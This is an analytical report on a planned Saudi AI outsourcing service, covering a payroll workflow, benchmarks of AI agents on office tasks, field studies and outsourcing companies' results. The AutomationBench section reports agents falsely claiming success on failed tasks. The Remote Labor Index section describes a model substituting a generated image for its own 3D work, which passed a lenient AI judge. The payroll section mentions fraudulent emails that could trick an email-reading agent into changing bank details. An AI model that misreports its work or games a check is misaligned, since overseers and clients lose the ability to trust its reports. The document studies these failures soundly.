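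Simple counts catch some of the mistakes. If the company had 997 employees, and 12 joined and 9 left, the list should have 1,000 names, so a list of 1,001 probably still includes a leaver. If the company has 20 teams and only 19 timesheets have arrived, the agent can chase the missing one. An unreported departure is harder to catch because the list looks complete, so the company keeps paying someone who has left.

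Next comes the calculation, which conventional payroll software should do. A warehouse supervisor has a basic salary of 6,000 riyals, a housing allowance of 1,500 and a transport allowance of 600. In November, he works ten hours of overtime at 37.50 riyals and takes two unpaid days off, each of which costs him a thirtieth of his 8,100 riyals. With an assumed social insurance deduction of 10% on salary and housing, his net pay is:

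8,100 + 375 − 540 − 750 = 7,185 riyals

The agent has to supply the ten hours and the two days correctly. People have to decide the rules, such as whether the housing allowance counts towards overtime, and EY's knowledge of Saudi payroll would be most useful here. The usual way to find a wrong rule is to run the old and new payrolls side by side for a month or two before switching, and to explain every difference, even of one riyal.

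The service would then compare the results with last month's. Humain hasn't described such checks, but competitors sell them. Workday's *Meet Payroll Agent* (2026) shows an agent that compares pay periods and flags unusual cases, such as three workers who had moved between companies and left arrears behind. Suppose the distributor flags every payslip that changes by more than 20%. The supervisor received 7,350 riyals in October, when he had no overtime or absences. If the agent misreads his ten hours of overtime as 100, his pay rises 44% to 10,560 riyals, and the check flags it. But if the agent misses one of his unpaid days, he gets 7,455 riyals, only 1.4% more than in October, and the check doesn't flag the error.

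Small errors that affect many people are more expensive. If an agent starts a new allowance of 150 riyals a month too early for 200 warehouse workers, the distributor overpays by 30,000 riyals. On an average net salary of 6,000 riyals, each payslip rises by 2.5% and the total payroll by 0.5%, so neither increase looks unusual. Comparing the total for each type of allowance would expose the mistake immediately. A person has to choose these comparisons and thresholds, because a threshold low enough to catch every error would also flag nearly every employee.

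Exceptions then go to a person. If the agents can't settle 10% of the 400 changes and the comparison flags another 45 payslips, a person has 85 cases to review, which takes about 14 hours, or roughly two working days, at ten minutes each. If the agents can't settle 30% of the changes, the review takes 27.5 hours. The number of people the service needs therefore depends largely on the exception rate, which Humain could publish without revealing anything about a client.

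The more dangerous cases are those that an agent settles wrongly and never passes on. To look for them, a payroll specialist could check a random 40 of the 360 changes that the agents settled alone. Two errors among the 40 would suggest about 18 in total, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. Finding two would be reason enough to check the other 320 before payday.

The distributor's finance director then approves the payroll. The director can't sensibly read 1,000 payslips, so the agent would prepare a summary with the total, the number of employees, the largest changes and the exceptions that a person decided. The director mainly decides whether the explanations make sense. The specialist who settled the exceptions shouldn't also approve the total, since people rarely spot their own mistakes. The software should also cancel the approval if any figure changes afterwards,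 or a late correction could reach the bank without anyone seeing it.

To pay the wages, the service sends a file to the bank or to a payroll platform. Many employers use the Saudi platform Mudad for this. According to ZenHR's *Mudad*, ZenHR's HR software sends payroll data to the platform automatically, tracks each payment, and can cancel or adjust transfers. Humain's launch and AWS announcements don't mention Mudad, so Humain or EY might still have to build a link to it.

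A bank will normally reject an account number that doesn't exist, and a person then has to get the right one from the employee. But the bank may accept a valid number that belongs to someone else. Fraudsters exploit this by emailing the payroll department in an employee's name and asking it to change the account. An agent that reads emails could be fooled as easily as a clerk, and many times in one night. The safest defence is a fixed rule outside the language model that puts any new account number on hold until the employee confirms it through a phone number already on file.

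Filing means reporting the wages to the authorities, including the social insurance agency. An agent could prepare the reports and compare the totals that the director approved, the bank paid and the report contains. If the director approved 1,000 payments and the bank rejected three, a report that lists 1,000 payments is wrong because only 997 people have been paid. A person has to decide how to correct it and answer any questions from the authorities.

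Finally, employees ask about their pay. The Employee Support Manager is meant to handle payslip requests and policy questions, so it could show the supervisor how two unpaid days reduced his salary by 540 riyals. If he says he worked one of those days, a person has to check with his manager and decide whether the company owes him money. These questions are also a last chance to find errors. When 30 warehouse workers ask about the same allowance in one morning, the agent should alert the payroll team instead of giving 30 separate explanations. This works better for underpayments than overpayments, because few employees report being overpaid.

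Answering questions is the step Humain has documented best, but automating it may save only a modest amount of time. ADP, a large US payroll company, advertises that its HR agents saved nearly 19,000 minutes of work in one month of 2025 across more than 600 organisations, or about half an hour each.

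## Tests and field studies of AI on office work

Neither of Humain and EY's announcements included test results, so the best evidence on what agents can do in an office comes from research on other companies' AI. Researchers have given agents realistic tasks and counted how many they completed, and a few have measured what happened when companies introduced AI. Humain One can run on models from several developers, so a leading model's score is a rough guide to what the service could achieve, although the software and staff around the model also matter.

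### Whole freelance projects

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional and has to deliver finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

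Three human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time. A project gets no credit if it is almost finished or if its file won't open.

In October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of the 240. A later model, Claude Fable 5 from the US developer Anthropic, reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects. The choice of model matters a lot, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

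A better test setup for the agents probably explains some of the earlier rise. For its tests of Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project, installed more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it found nothing more to fix or spending reached $150 per project. That limit is reasonable for an architect's floor plan, but it is far more than a payroll provider could spend on calculating one employee's overtime.

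The index is only a loose guide to outsourced office work. Its projects include jewellery design, animated advertisements and bathroom renovations. An agent that models a ring badly may still process invoices well. In the 2025 tests, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Missing parts would be just as serious in a payroll, but amateurish graphics wouldn't matter. The index also excludes projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, although outsourcing staff do both every day.

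### Tasks across business software

Zapier, whose software connects business applications, created a test much closer to the Saudi plan. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) includes tasks in finance, human resources, customer support and three other areas. The AI agent gets a single instruction to carry out in simulated versions of 47 applications, such as email, spreadsheets and customer databases. It must work out which applications it needs and how to operate them through their APIs. When it stops, a program checks the resulting data, and every check has to pass.

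In one sample task on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a deal as won and notify the right team. Three customers have nearly identical names, the spreadsheet holds two exchange rates, and an outdated row puts the customer in the wrong category. The rule about whom to notify is in an email that the agent has to find. To pass, the agent must update the right record, convert €120,000 into $156,000 at the newer rate, and email two teams but not three others. It scores zero if it copies in one wrong team, even if it does everything else correctly.

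In April 2026, every model completed less than 10% of all tasks, and the best score in finance was 8.3%, according to Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief*. Scores are now much higher.

| Area | Best model on Zapier's leaderboard | Second-best model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon, 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 68% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon, 65% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60% |
| Customer support | Gemini 4 Carbon, 46% | Gemini 4 Argon, 45% |
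| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra, 43% | Gemini 4 Argon, 39% |

The Gemini models come from Google. Human resources, the field of most of Humain's launch agents, has the lowest score in the table.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that agents can do 65% of a finance department's work, because Shepard and Salimans started from workflows that are difficult to automate and made the tasks harder if models found them too easy, for example by adding irrelevant records or rules that override one another. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, completed 97%. Much payroll work is closer to these simple tasks. The test is also harder than work in a real office because the agent can't ask anyone a question, such as which of two people with the same name an email refers to.

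In the April tests, Shepard and Salimans found that agents often reported success on tasks they had failed. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model at the time, did this in 72% of its failures, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 91%. Agents gave up on a search too early, or handled only some of the emails in a batch and then reported the whole batch as done.

In an outsourced process, such failures would not reach a person as exceptions. Suppose an agent completes 65 of 100 finance tasks and falsely reports success on 72% of the rest. About 10 tasks would then go to a person as unfinished, and about 25 would be wrong without any warning. Simple counts like those in the payroll example would catch some of these errors, such as skipped emails in a batch. Zapier's leaderboard still shows the April figures, so it is unclear whether newer models are better at detecting their own failures.

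### Work in Arabic

A Saudi service would also have to handle documents and messages in Arabic, and the Arabic tests are newer and less like payroll work than the English ones. The closest to general office work is the Arabic File-Processing Benchmark, which *Jais 3* (2026) introduced along with a new Arabic-centred model. In its 220 professional tasks, an agent reads Arabic work documents and produces finished office files. One of them is work that a newspaper in Morocco might give to a data journalist who covers culture. The tasks also test abilities that English tests don't, such as reading Arabic text correctly from a PDF and laying out a page from right to left.

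This benchmark doesn't test whether agents can change records in a client's systems, as a payroll agent must, because its agents only deliver files. Its instructions are also in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, while a warehouse manager's message about overtime may well be in dialect with some English mixed in.

*Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) introduces a test of whether a model that receives a request in Arabic calls the right software function with the right details, as it would need to do to change a record after reading a message. Developers train most models largely on English, and the paper describes the effect of Arabic instructions on this ability as still unclear. Names could be a problem, for example, because an Arabic email spells محمد in only one way, but the staff database may have it as Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed.

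*SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on finance in Arabic, using exam questions from several Arabic-speaking countries and questions on Islamic finance and company reports. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 65% of the multiple-choice accounting questions and 73% of the business questions. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

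The same study includes one of the few finance-related results for Allam. As released, Arabic-centred models scored in the bottom quarter of the 20 models. After the researchers gave a small, 7-billion-parameter version of Allam extra training on their own questions, it answered 94% of the business questions correctly, 21 percentage points more than GPT-5. This is encouraging for Humain because it suggests that a modest amount of specialised training can make up for a model's small size. But the training and test questions came from the same collection of exams, so part of the gain may not carry over to other material. Exam questions also contain all the information needed to answer them, whereas a payroll clerk often has to track down missing information.

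*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) tested Humain's own chatbot, Humain Chat, on formal Arabic, five dialects, factual knowledge, arithmetic and safety. Nacar entered 23 prompts five times each and had three AI models from other developers score the 115 answers. Nacar concluded that Allam was ready for practical use. That may be fair for a chatbot, but the test didn't involve operating other software, so it provides little evidence about Allam as the basis of an agent.

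### Small errors over many steps

A model can complete most of the objectives in its tasks and still fail nearly half of the tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs *AutomationBench-AA*, a version of Zapier's test that gives credit for each objective within a task. Gemini 4 Carbon completes 94% of these objectives. Under Zapier's all-or-nothing scoring, Anthropic lists the same model at 53.9%. If every task had ten objectives and the model had an independent 94% chance of completing each, it would pass about 54% of tasks (0.94^10 ≈ 0.54). Real tasks vary in length, so this is only an illustration.

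If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% reduces the share of failed 20-step tasks from 18% to 2%. This is why agents can seem to become useful suddenly. A model that improves steadily at single steps will fail nearly every long task for a while and then start to complete most of them.

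In finance, one failure can cost more than many successes save. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on the finance work of construction companies, argues that a cautious finance director couldn't adopt an agent that is only "usually right". The test includes deliberate discrepancies between the simulated systems, such as costs for work that nobody had invoiced yet. The agent is supposed to understand and report these discrepancies rather than quietly make the numbers match.

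The formula applies only if nobody catches a mistake before the end. If a check after every step catches 90% of the errors and a person corrects them, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and 20 steps succeed 98% of the time rather than 82%. The checks take time, though. Over 1,000 tasks of 20 steps each, the agent makes about 200 errors and the check catches 180 of them. If it also flags 2% of the correct steps, people must also review nearly 400 false alarms.

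Errors also aren't independent. If an agent makes 20 errors across 100 tasks of 20 steps each, about 18 tasks go wrong when the errors are spread at random, but only one does when they all follow from a document the agent misread at the start of that task. A single error can also affect many people, as when one wrong start date for an allowance affected 200 workers in the payroll example.

Results from the Remote Labor Index support the view that a project's length alone is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI agents. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate was flat or rose slightly on projects that took human professionals longer, whereas it should fall if independent errors were the main problem. The type of work seems to matter more. Agents could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music,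 which a skilled person does quickly.

How much checks help depends on who or what does them, and AI can be too lenient when it checks AI work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. On newer models, it accepted far too much. It accepted 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of the work of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

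The office equivalent would be a report of matching totals that nobody has compared with the bank statement. A second agent can still be useful, since the critic agent in the same project improved the work, but it seems better suited to finding errors than to certifying that there are none. To certify that, a provider would still need the fixed comparisons of totals and the human spot checks from the payroll example.

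### When AI assists accountants and support staff

Benchmarks leave out the colleagues, customers and managers who, in a real company, catch some of an agent's mistakes and cause others. Studies inside companies include these people, but most of the early ones measured AI that helped people do their jobs. For example, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer support staff using models that are now several generations old. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) cites it as evidence that AI tools help support staff resolve problems faster, but notes that people remain in charge of the main task in this kind of research. Faster support staff benefit an outsourcing company, but these studies don't show what happens if AI replaces the staff.

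Accounting is closer to the Saudi plan. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* describes a study in which Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies. They worked with a company that sells AI accounting software, which sorts transactions into accounts, summarises contracts and flags unusual entries. An accountant decides what to do with the results.

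Accountants who used AI finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) puts the average without AI at about 21.6 days after the end of the month, so they took roughly 35% less time. Heavy users also spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week. They supported 55% more clients per week, but the number of different clients overall did not differ significantly (CFO Brew, 2025), so they may have served largely the same clients more often.

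These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of AI from the kind of accountant who adopts it. A well-organised accountant may be quicker both to try new software and to finish the accounts. Nearly all the people surveyed used the partner company's software or worked for it, so they probably liked such tools more than most accountants do. Choi and Xie also ran a small pilot experiment that assigned AI at random, and the participants who had it categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This makes it more likely that AI caused at least some of the difference.

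There is less evidence on quality. Companies whose accountants used AI spread their transactions across 12% more accounts. This makes the books more detailed, but transactions can still be recorded in the wrong account.

These results don't show that a provider could halve its staff. If ten bookkeepers each save 3.5 hours a week, together they save 35 hours, which is less than one full-time job. The bookkeepers in the study spent the time they saved talking to clients and checking quality. A service in which AI agents do most of the work would need to save far more time, and studies of AI that assists workers can't show whether that is possible.

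These studies are more useful as evidence about the people who review AI's work. MIT Sloan reports that accountants tended to follow the software's suggestion even when its classification of a transaction was uncertain. Stanford's business school reports that experienced accountants were better at intervening, while junior staff more often accepted results "at face value, even when those outputs are flagged as uncertain." Junior staff also gained less from the software.

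An outsourcing provider has an incentive to use junior reviewers rather than experienced ones, because they are cheaper and checking pre-filled answers looks like junior work. But once agents have handled the routine cases, the hard ones are left, and a reviewer can approve a wrong suggestion with one click. A prospective client could reasonably require that reviewers have run a payroll before, and could test them by adding a few deliberate errors.

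### When AI takes over a whole stage

Jabarian and Henkel's study comes closest to the Saudi plan because an outsourcing company used AI for an entire stage of its work. PSG Global Solutions, part of Teleperformance, recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large US and European companies. Between March and June 2025, it randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent disclosed that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview and the applicant's test results and made the hiring decision.

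| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications assigned | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Share that led to a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Median time from application to first interview attempt* | 0.51 days | 0.32 days |
| Median time from first interview contact to decision* | 2.58 days | 6.69 days |
| Median time from application to first day at work* | 19 days | 22 days |

*Applicants interviewed remotely who went on to start a job.

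For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about ten more job offers, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it after a month. Only 15% of the company's recruiters had expected more offers. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI.

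Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the accounting study, since the groups differed only by chance before the interview. However, the treatment changed slightly more than the interviewer, because recruiters reviewed their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other. They scored the AI's interviews higher, so some of the additional offers may reflect how people judge an interview they didn't conduct. The better retention suggests that the additional hires were at least no worse.

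The delays are the most useful result for anyone planning an AI-native process. The AI reached applicants sooner because it was available around the clock, but the interviews then waited for a human to review them. Hiring took about three days longer, though the difference was only marginally statistically significant. A payroll service could have the same delay at human review if its agents processed changes overnight and left the exceptions for two specialists on the day before payday.

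The savings were also uncertain. Jabarian and Henkel estimated that a human interview cost about $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. Setting up the AI system would cost another $10,000. At the lowest AI price, the system would pay for itself after 8,475 interviews, and at the highest price it never would. If a human interview cost $6.37, as in a high-wage country, the system would pay for itself after 1,972 interviews at the lowest AI price. These estimates are rough, and the researchers adjusted them to avoid overstating the cost of human interviewers. They still show that replacing cheap labour with AI can save very little, even when the AI does the job well.

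About 5% of applicants ended the interview call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7% of the interviews. The company could tolerate this because it had a steady supply of applicants, but an employer can't accept losing 7% of its payslips.

Interviews can also be useful even when they are incomplete. Only 42% of the AI interviews and 39% of the human ones counted as comprehensive, meaning that they covered enough of the required topics and had a natural beginning and end. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian considers voice AI best suited to high-volume, structured roles for now. Payroll is also high-volume and structured, but it allows much less error, because a payroll calculation that skips an allowance is wrong, while a recruiter can still make a sensible decision after an interview that skipped a question.

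PSG supplied the data, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position there after the study ended. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which limits how freely they could choose among results. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, points out the broader concern that the experiment covers a single company, country and type of job.

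Results elsewhere are mixed. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) describes two experiments at a recruitment platform that used AI interviews to help choose a shortlist. Candidates shortlisted this way passed the final human interview more often than candidates chosen from CVs alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one comparison and 20 in the other. Both estimates are imprecise. The true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points in the first comparison, and could be zero in the second. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study that found AI callers were less effective than people at collecting debts. Debt collectors have to persuade people to pay, which may be harder for an AI than collecting information from applicants who want a job.

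Good averages can also hide problems for particular groups of people. The review of AI recruitment includes a 2026 audit by Galdón-Clavell of a public employment service that had partly automated a seven-stage process for matching people to vacancies. In about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, the groups compared had similar results overall, but differences appeared between them at particular ages and salary levels. Similarly, a payroll that is 99.5% accurate could have most of its errors among night-shift workers, whose pay is the most complicated.

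The audit couldn't determine whether the differences came from the software vendor, the staff, the data or the process. A client of Humain and EY would have the same difficulty if it only counted wrong payslips at the end of the month. To find the cause of an error, it would need a record of which agent or person made each change to an employee's pay and who approved it.

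## Results at outsourcing companies that use AI

Large outsourcing companies already use AI in their clients' work, and those listed on a stock exchange regularly publish their revenue. Their accounts are therefore a fair guide to whether clients are buying more or less outsourcing as AI improves. It is harder to tell from them how much of the work AI does, because companies must report revenue but can choose which AI figures to publish, if any.

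### Three large providers

Capgemini is a French technology and consulting group with a large outsourcing business. Teleperformance, now called TP, mainly runs customer service for other companies and owns the recruitment firm in the AI interview experiment. Genpact began as General Electric's back office and specialises in finance work, so it is probably the closest of the three to what Humain and EY plan.

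| Third quarter of 2026 | Capgemini | Teleperformance | Genpact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €6.07 billion | €2.53 billion | $1.39 billion |
| Change over a year* | +11.7% | −1.2% | +7.5% |
| Back-office or core outsourcing work | Double-digit growth, without acquisitions | Double-digit growth | About 0% |

*Without currency effects. Teleperformance's figure also leaves out acquisitions.

Capgemini grew fastest, but much of that growth came from acquisitions. In October 2025, it completed its purchase of WNS, a company that runs finance, customer service and other functions for clients. In July 2026, Capgemini (2026) forecast growth of 8.5–9% for the year, including about 5 percentage points from acquisitions. It forecast only 3–4% for the fourth quarter, when the previous year's figures will include WNS.

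The purchase also inflates the results of the division that includes outsourcing. *Capgemini Q3 revenue rises 11.7% as AI demand drives second upgrade* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that the division's revenue rose 26.9%. Like-for-like growth is a better measure because it removes the effect of the purchase. On that basis, revenue grew by at least 10% at Intelligent Business Operations, which combines the outsourcing businesses of Capgemini and WNS. Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, attributes this growth to clients who want to redesign their operations around AI agents. That is encouraging for Humain and EY, who want to sell this kind of redesign, although a client can sign such a contract long before agents do most of the work.

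Teleperformance's results are the clearest sign that AI is taking work from an outsourcing company. Its revenue fell 1.7% like for like in the first half of 2026, but would have risen 1.7% without Trust & Safety, which includes services such as moderating content on online platforms. Teleperformance's *2026 first half results* (2026) attributes the sharp decline in these services to stronger competition and to faster automation, which reduced the volume of work. If Trust & Safety had made up a tenth of revenue a year earlier (a hypothetical share), it would have had to shrink by about a third to account for the difference.

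Content moderation is in some ways easier to automate than payroll because it consists of a huge number of separate decisions, and a mistake in one seldom affects the next. Many platforms that outsource moderation also develop AI, so they can automate the work in-house, stop paying for outsourced hours and keep all the savings. A Saudi bank with a strong technology department could likewise use AI payroll agents from Humain's marketplace instead of buying the outsourcing service.

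Teleperformance's other work has done better. Customer service, its largest line of business, kept growing by a few percent, even though companies have had several years to replace call centres with chatbots. According to ABC Bourse's *TP ajuste son objectif de chiffre d'affaires 2026* (2026), back-office services had strong double-digit growth in the third quarter. Total revenue still fell 1.2% like for like, but excluding Trust & Safety it grew 2.0%.

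In July, Teleperformance expected its 2026 revenue to grow by 0–2%, but by November it was forecasting a decline, according to ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026). BFM Bourse's *Victime expiatoire de l'IA, l'ex-Teleperformance TP livre une croissance décevante* calls the company a sacrificial victim of AI and reports that its shares fell 15%. The shares had also fallen about 3% when its American competitor Concentrix lowered its own outlook, according to BFM Bourse's *TP sous pression*. Share prices mostly reflect what investors expect to happen to these companies, so they are weak evidence of how much call-centre work AI has already replaced.

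Genpact's revenue growth came almost entirely from technology. The investment newsletter Bee Spoke Investing (2026) reports in *G* that revenue from Advanced Technology Solutions rose 30.3% to $405 million, while revenue from Core Business Services stayed at about $980 million. Core revenue may have stayed flat because AI reduced the hours that existing clients pay for while new clients made up the difference, or because very little changed.

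Genpact also had trouble turning its growth into cash. Over nine months, cash from its operations fell to $142 million from $526 million a year earlier, although net income rose. Much of the gap came from money clients still owed. They may well pay later, but until they do, the extra revenue is weaker evidence that they are satisfied.

### How much of the work does AI do?

Most of the AI figures these companies publicise count projects or orders, and none measures the share of a client's work that AI agents complete without a person.

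Teleperformance had more than 1,100 AI projects running in June 2026, 2.3 times as many as a year earlier. One project might be a tool that suggests replies to a team of 20, and another might handle every call for a telephone company, so the total could double while the amount of automated work barely changed. *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that Cognizant, the American company that works with the Saudi outsourcer upsource, has more than 8,500 AI "engagements", a count that also doesn't measure how much work is automated.

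Cognizant also reports that over half of its software development is "AI-assisted". This figure is closer to a share of work, but it could count both a programmer who accepts one suggested line and one who lets an agent write a whole program. It also concerns software, where automated tests can often catch mistakes before anyone uses the program, while a payroll department has fewer such tests.

Capgemini's best-known AI figure is the share of its bookings, or signed orders for future work, that relate to AI. The investment bank Jefferies put this share at about 8% in October 2025, up from roughly 7% in the first half of that year, according to *Capgemini raises 2025 outlook after stronger-than-expected Q3 results*. The figure is now a year old, and it doesn't show how much of Capgemini's own work is done by AI. An order to build an AI system for a client would count towards the 8% even if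 people did all the building. If Capgemini started using agents to process invoices under an old contract, that contract wouldn't count as a new AI order.

Surveys of clients have a similar problem. The 79% in Genpact's *79% of Enterprises Report AI Agents in Production* (2026) could include companies with a single agent that answers questions about holidays as well as companies whose agents run their accounts. The survey also found that only 15% of companies had fully connected their AI investment to profit and loss. This figure is more interesting because it suggests that most buyers can't yet trace what they get for their money. But a company that hasn't fully measured its return may still have one, and Genpact has an interest in the result because it sells help with making AI profitable.

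An outsourcing company could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing three figures for one client: the number of transactions handled, the share passed to a person, and the hours people spent on them before and after AI was introduced. Companies have some good reasons not to publish these figures, since competitors could use them to estimate costs and clients could use them to demand a discount. A provider that has to pass too many transactions to people has another reason to withhold them, so the published figures probably come from the more successful projects.

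### Jobs

Capgemini had 417,500 employees in September 2026, 62,800 more than a year earlier. The increase came mainly from the addition of WNS's staff, so it is not evidence that AI creates jobs. Headcount fell by 5,800, or 1.4%, in the first half of 2026 and barely changed in the third quarter.

Revenue from Intelligent Business Operations was growing by over 10% while the group's headcount was falling, as one would expect if AI let each employee do more. But the headcount covers all of Capgemini, including its consultants and engineers, so the jobs may have been lost in other divisions. The company was also restructuring, and expected the benefits mainly in continental Europe. In those six months its workforce shrank by 1.7% in high-cost countries and by 1.2% offshore. If AI were mainly replacing routine outsourced work, one might expect the larger fall offshore, where companies usually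 put such work, but the difference is too small to prove much either way.

Teleperformance spent €109 million on restructuring in the first half of 2026, under what it calls an AI and efficiency programme. It expects annual savings of €150–170 million, equal to about 1.6% of its revenue. Some of the savings come from ordinary overhead cuts, and the company doesn't separate out those that depend on AI. Even if AI accounted for all of the savings, they would be far smaller than the cost reductions of half or more that companies selling AI agents often have in mind.

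Other factors can easily affect an outsourcing company's results as much as AI does. Teleperformance's first-quarter report, *TP* (2026), attributes the slow start of new contracts to geopolitical turmoil and offshoring, which means moving work to cheaper countries. If a client moves 100 customer service jobs from Portugal to Egypt and the monthly price per job falls from €3,000 to €1,500, Teleperformance's revenue from those jobs halves, even though it employs as many people as before and has automated nothing.

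Exchange rates also affect revenue growth figures. ABC Bourse reports that Teleperformance's third-quarter revenue rose 1.0% as published but fell 1.2% like for like, so whether the company appears to have grown depends on which figure is used.

AI also creates some outsourced work. One of Teleperformance's fastest-growing businesses prepares data for AI developers, with people labelling examples and judging answers. These jobs don't necessarily go to the people who lose work to AI. For example, a content moderator in one country may lose a job to a model that a data worker in another country helped train.

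### Why the exception rate matters so much

The saving from AI depends mostly on how many cases still need a person. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 invoices a month and each takes a clerk ten minutes, or about 1,667 hours in total. The provider then introduces AI agents, which pass 20% of the invoices to people as exceptions. These still take ten minutes each, or 333 hours. People also check 5% of the remaining 8,000 invoices at five minutes each, which adds 33 hours. The new total is about 367 hours, 78% less than before.

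If the agents pass 50% of the invoices to people, those people need about 854 hours, and the saving drops to 49%. All of these figures are invented, but they are enough to compare the effects of different exception rates.

| Invoices passed to people | Minutes per exception | Hours left | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 123 | 93% |
| 20% | 10 | 367 | 78% |
| 50% | 10 | 854 | 49% |
| 20% | 20 | 700 | 58% |

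Each additional percentage point of exceptions adds about 16 hours of work a month. Checking more invoices takes much less time. At an exception rate of 20%, the provider could double the share of invoices it checks, from 5% to 10%, in another 33 hours, about as many as two extra percentage points of exceptions would add. Even if it checked every invoice that the agents settled, it would still save 40% of the original hours. A provider that says it can't afford more checks is therefore probably choosing to keep a higher margin.

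The last row of the table may be the most realistic. The invoices left for people are the hard ones, such as those with a missing order number, a disputed delivery or a supplier who has changed bank accounts. If these take 20 minutes each, handling 20% of the invoices takes 40% of the original hours, not counting any time spent on checking. A provider that bases its forecast on the average time per invoice will hire too few people.

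An exception rate can also fall because the provider lets its agents settle doubtful invoices that they used to pass on. If this cut the rate from 20% to 10%, it would save about 160 hours a month. But if the agents got 15% of those 1,000 invoices wrong, the client would have 150 more incorrect payments, and checking 5% of invoices would find only seven or eight of them. A client should therefore ask for both the exception rate and the error rate among cases that agents settled alone.

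Much of the exception rate is outside the provider's control. If half of a client's suppliers send photographs of paper invoices and its buyers often forget to record their orders, even an excellent agent will have to pass many cases to people. The same software could have an exception rate of 10% at one company and 40% at another. A provider's average across its clients is therefore a poor guide to a new client's rate, and a month's trial on that client's own invoices would give a better estimate than any published figure.

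### Who gets the saving

At first, a provider that charges per invoice keeps what it saves. Suppose the client in the example pays 12 riyals per invoice, a clerk costs 60 riyals an hour, and the agents cost 20,000 riyals a month to run.

| Monthly figures in riyals | Before AI | AI, 20% exceptions | AI, 50% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's costs | 100,000 | 42,000 | 71,250 |
| Margin at 12 riyals per invoice | 20,000 | 78,000 | 48,750 |
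| Margin at 7 riyals per invoice | −30,000 | 28,000 | −1,250 |

A margin of 78,000 riyals on a bill of 120,000 will attract competitors. If one offers the same service for 7 riyals per invoice, the client saves 50,000 riyals a month. A provider with 20% exceptions can match that price and still earn more than it did before AI. At that price, a provider with 50% exceptions would lose money, and one that still does everything by hand would lose 30,000 riyals a month.

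The provider's revenue from this client has fallen 42%, although it processes as many invoices as before and its margin has grown. A company's revenue can therefore shrink because its automation works well, so Teleperformance's falling revenue doesn't by itself show that its clients are unhappy or that its AI has failed.

There is some evidence that competition is already pushing prices down. Teleperformance cites stronger competition as well as automation in Trust & Safety, where automation has gone furthest. Its profit margin before one-off costs was 13.6% in the first half of both 2025 and 2026, and its core business margin fell from 11.0% to 10.5%, mostly because of wage inflation in Latin America and exchange rates. Capgemini's operating margin rose only from 12.4% to 12.5%. Neither company seems to be keeping a large saving from AI. Either the savings are still small, or clients are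 getting most of them, or higher costs elsewhere are absorbing them.

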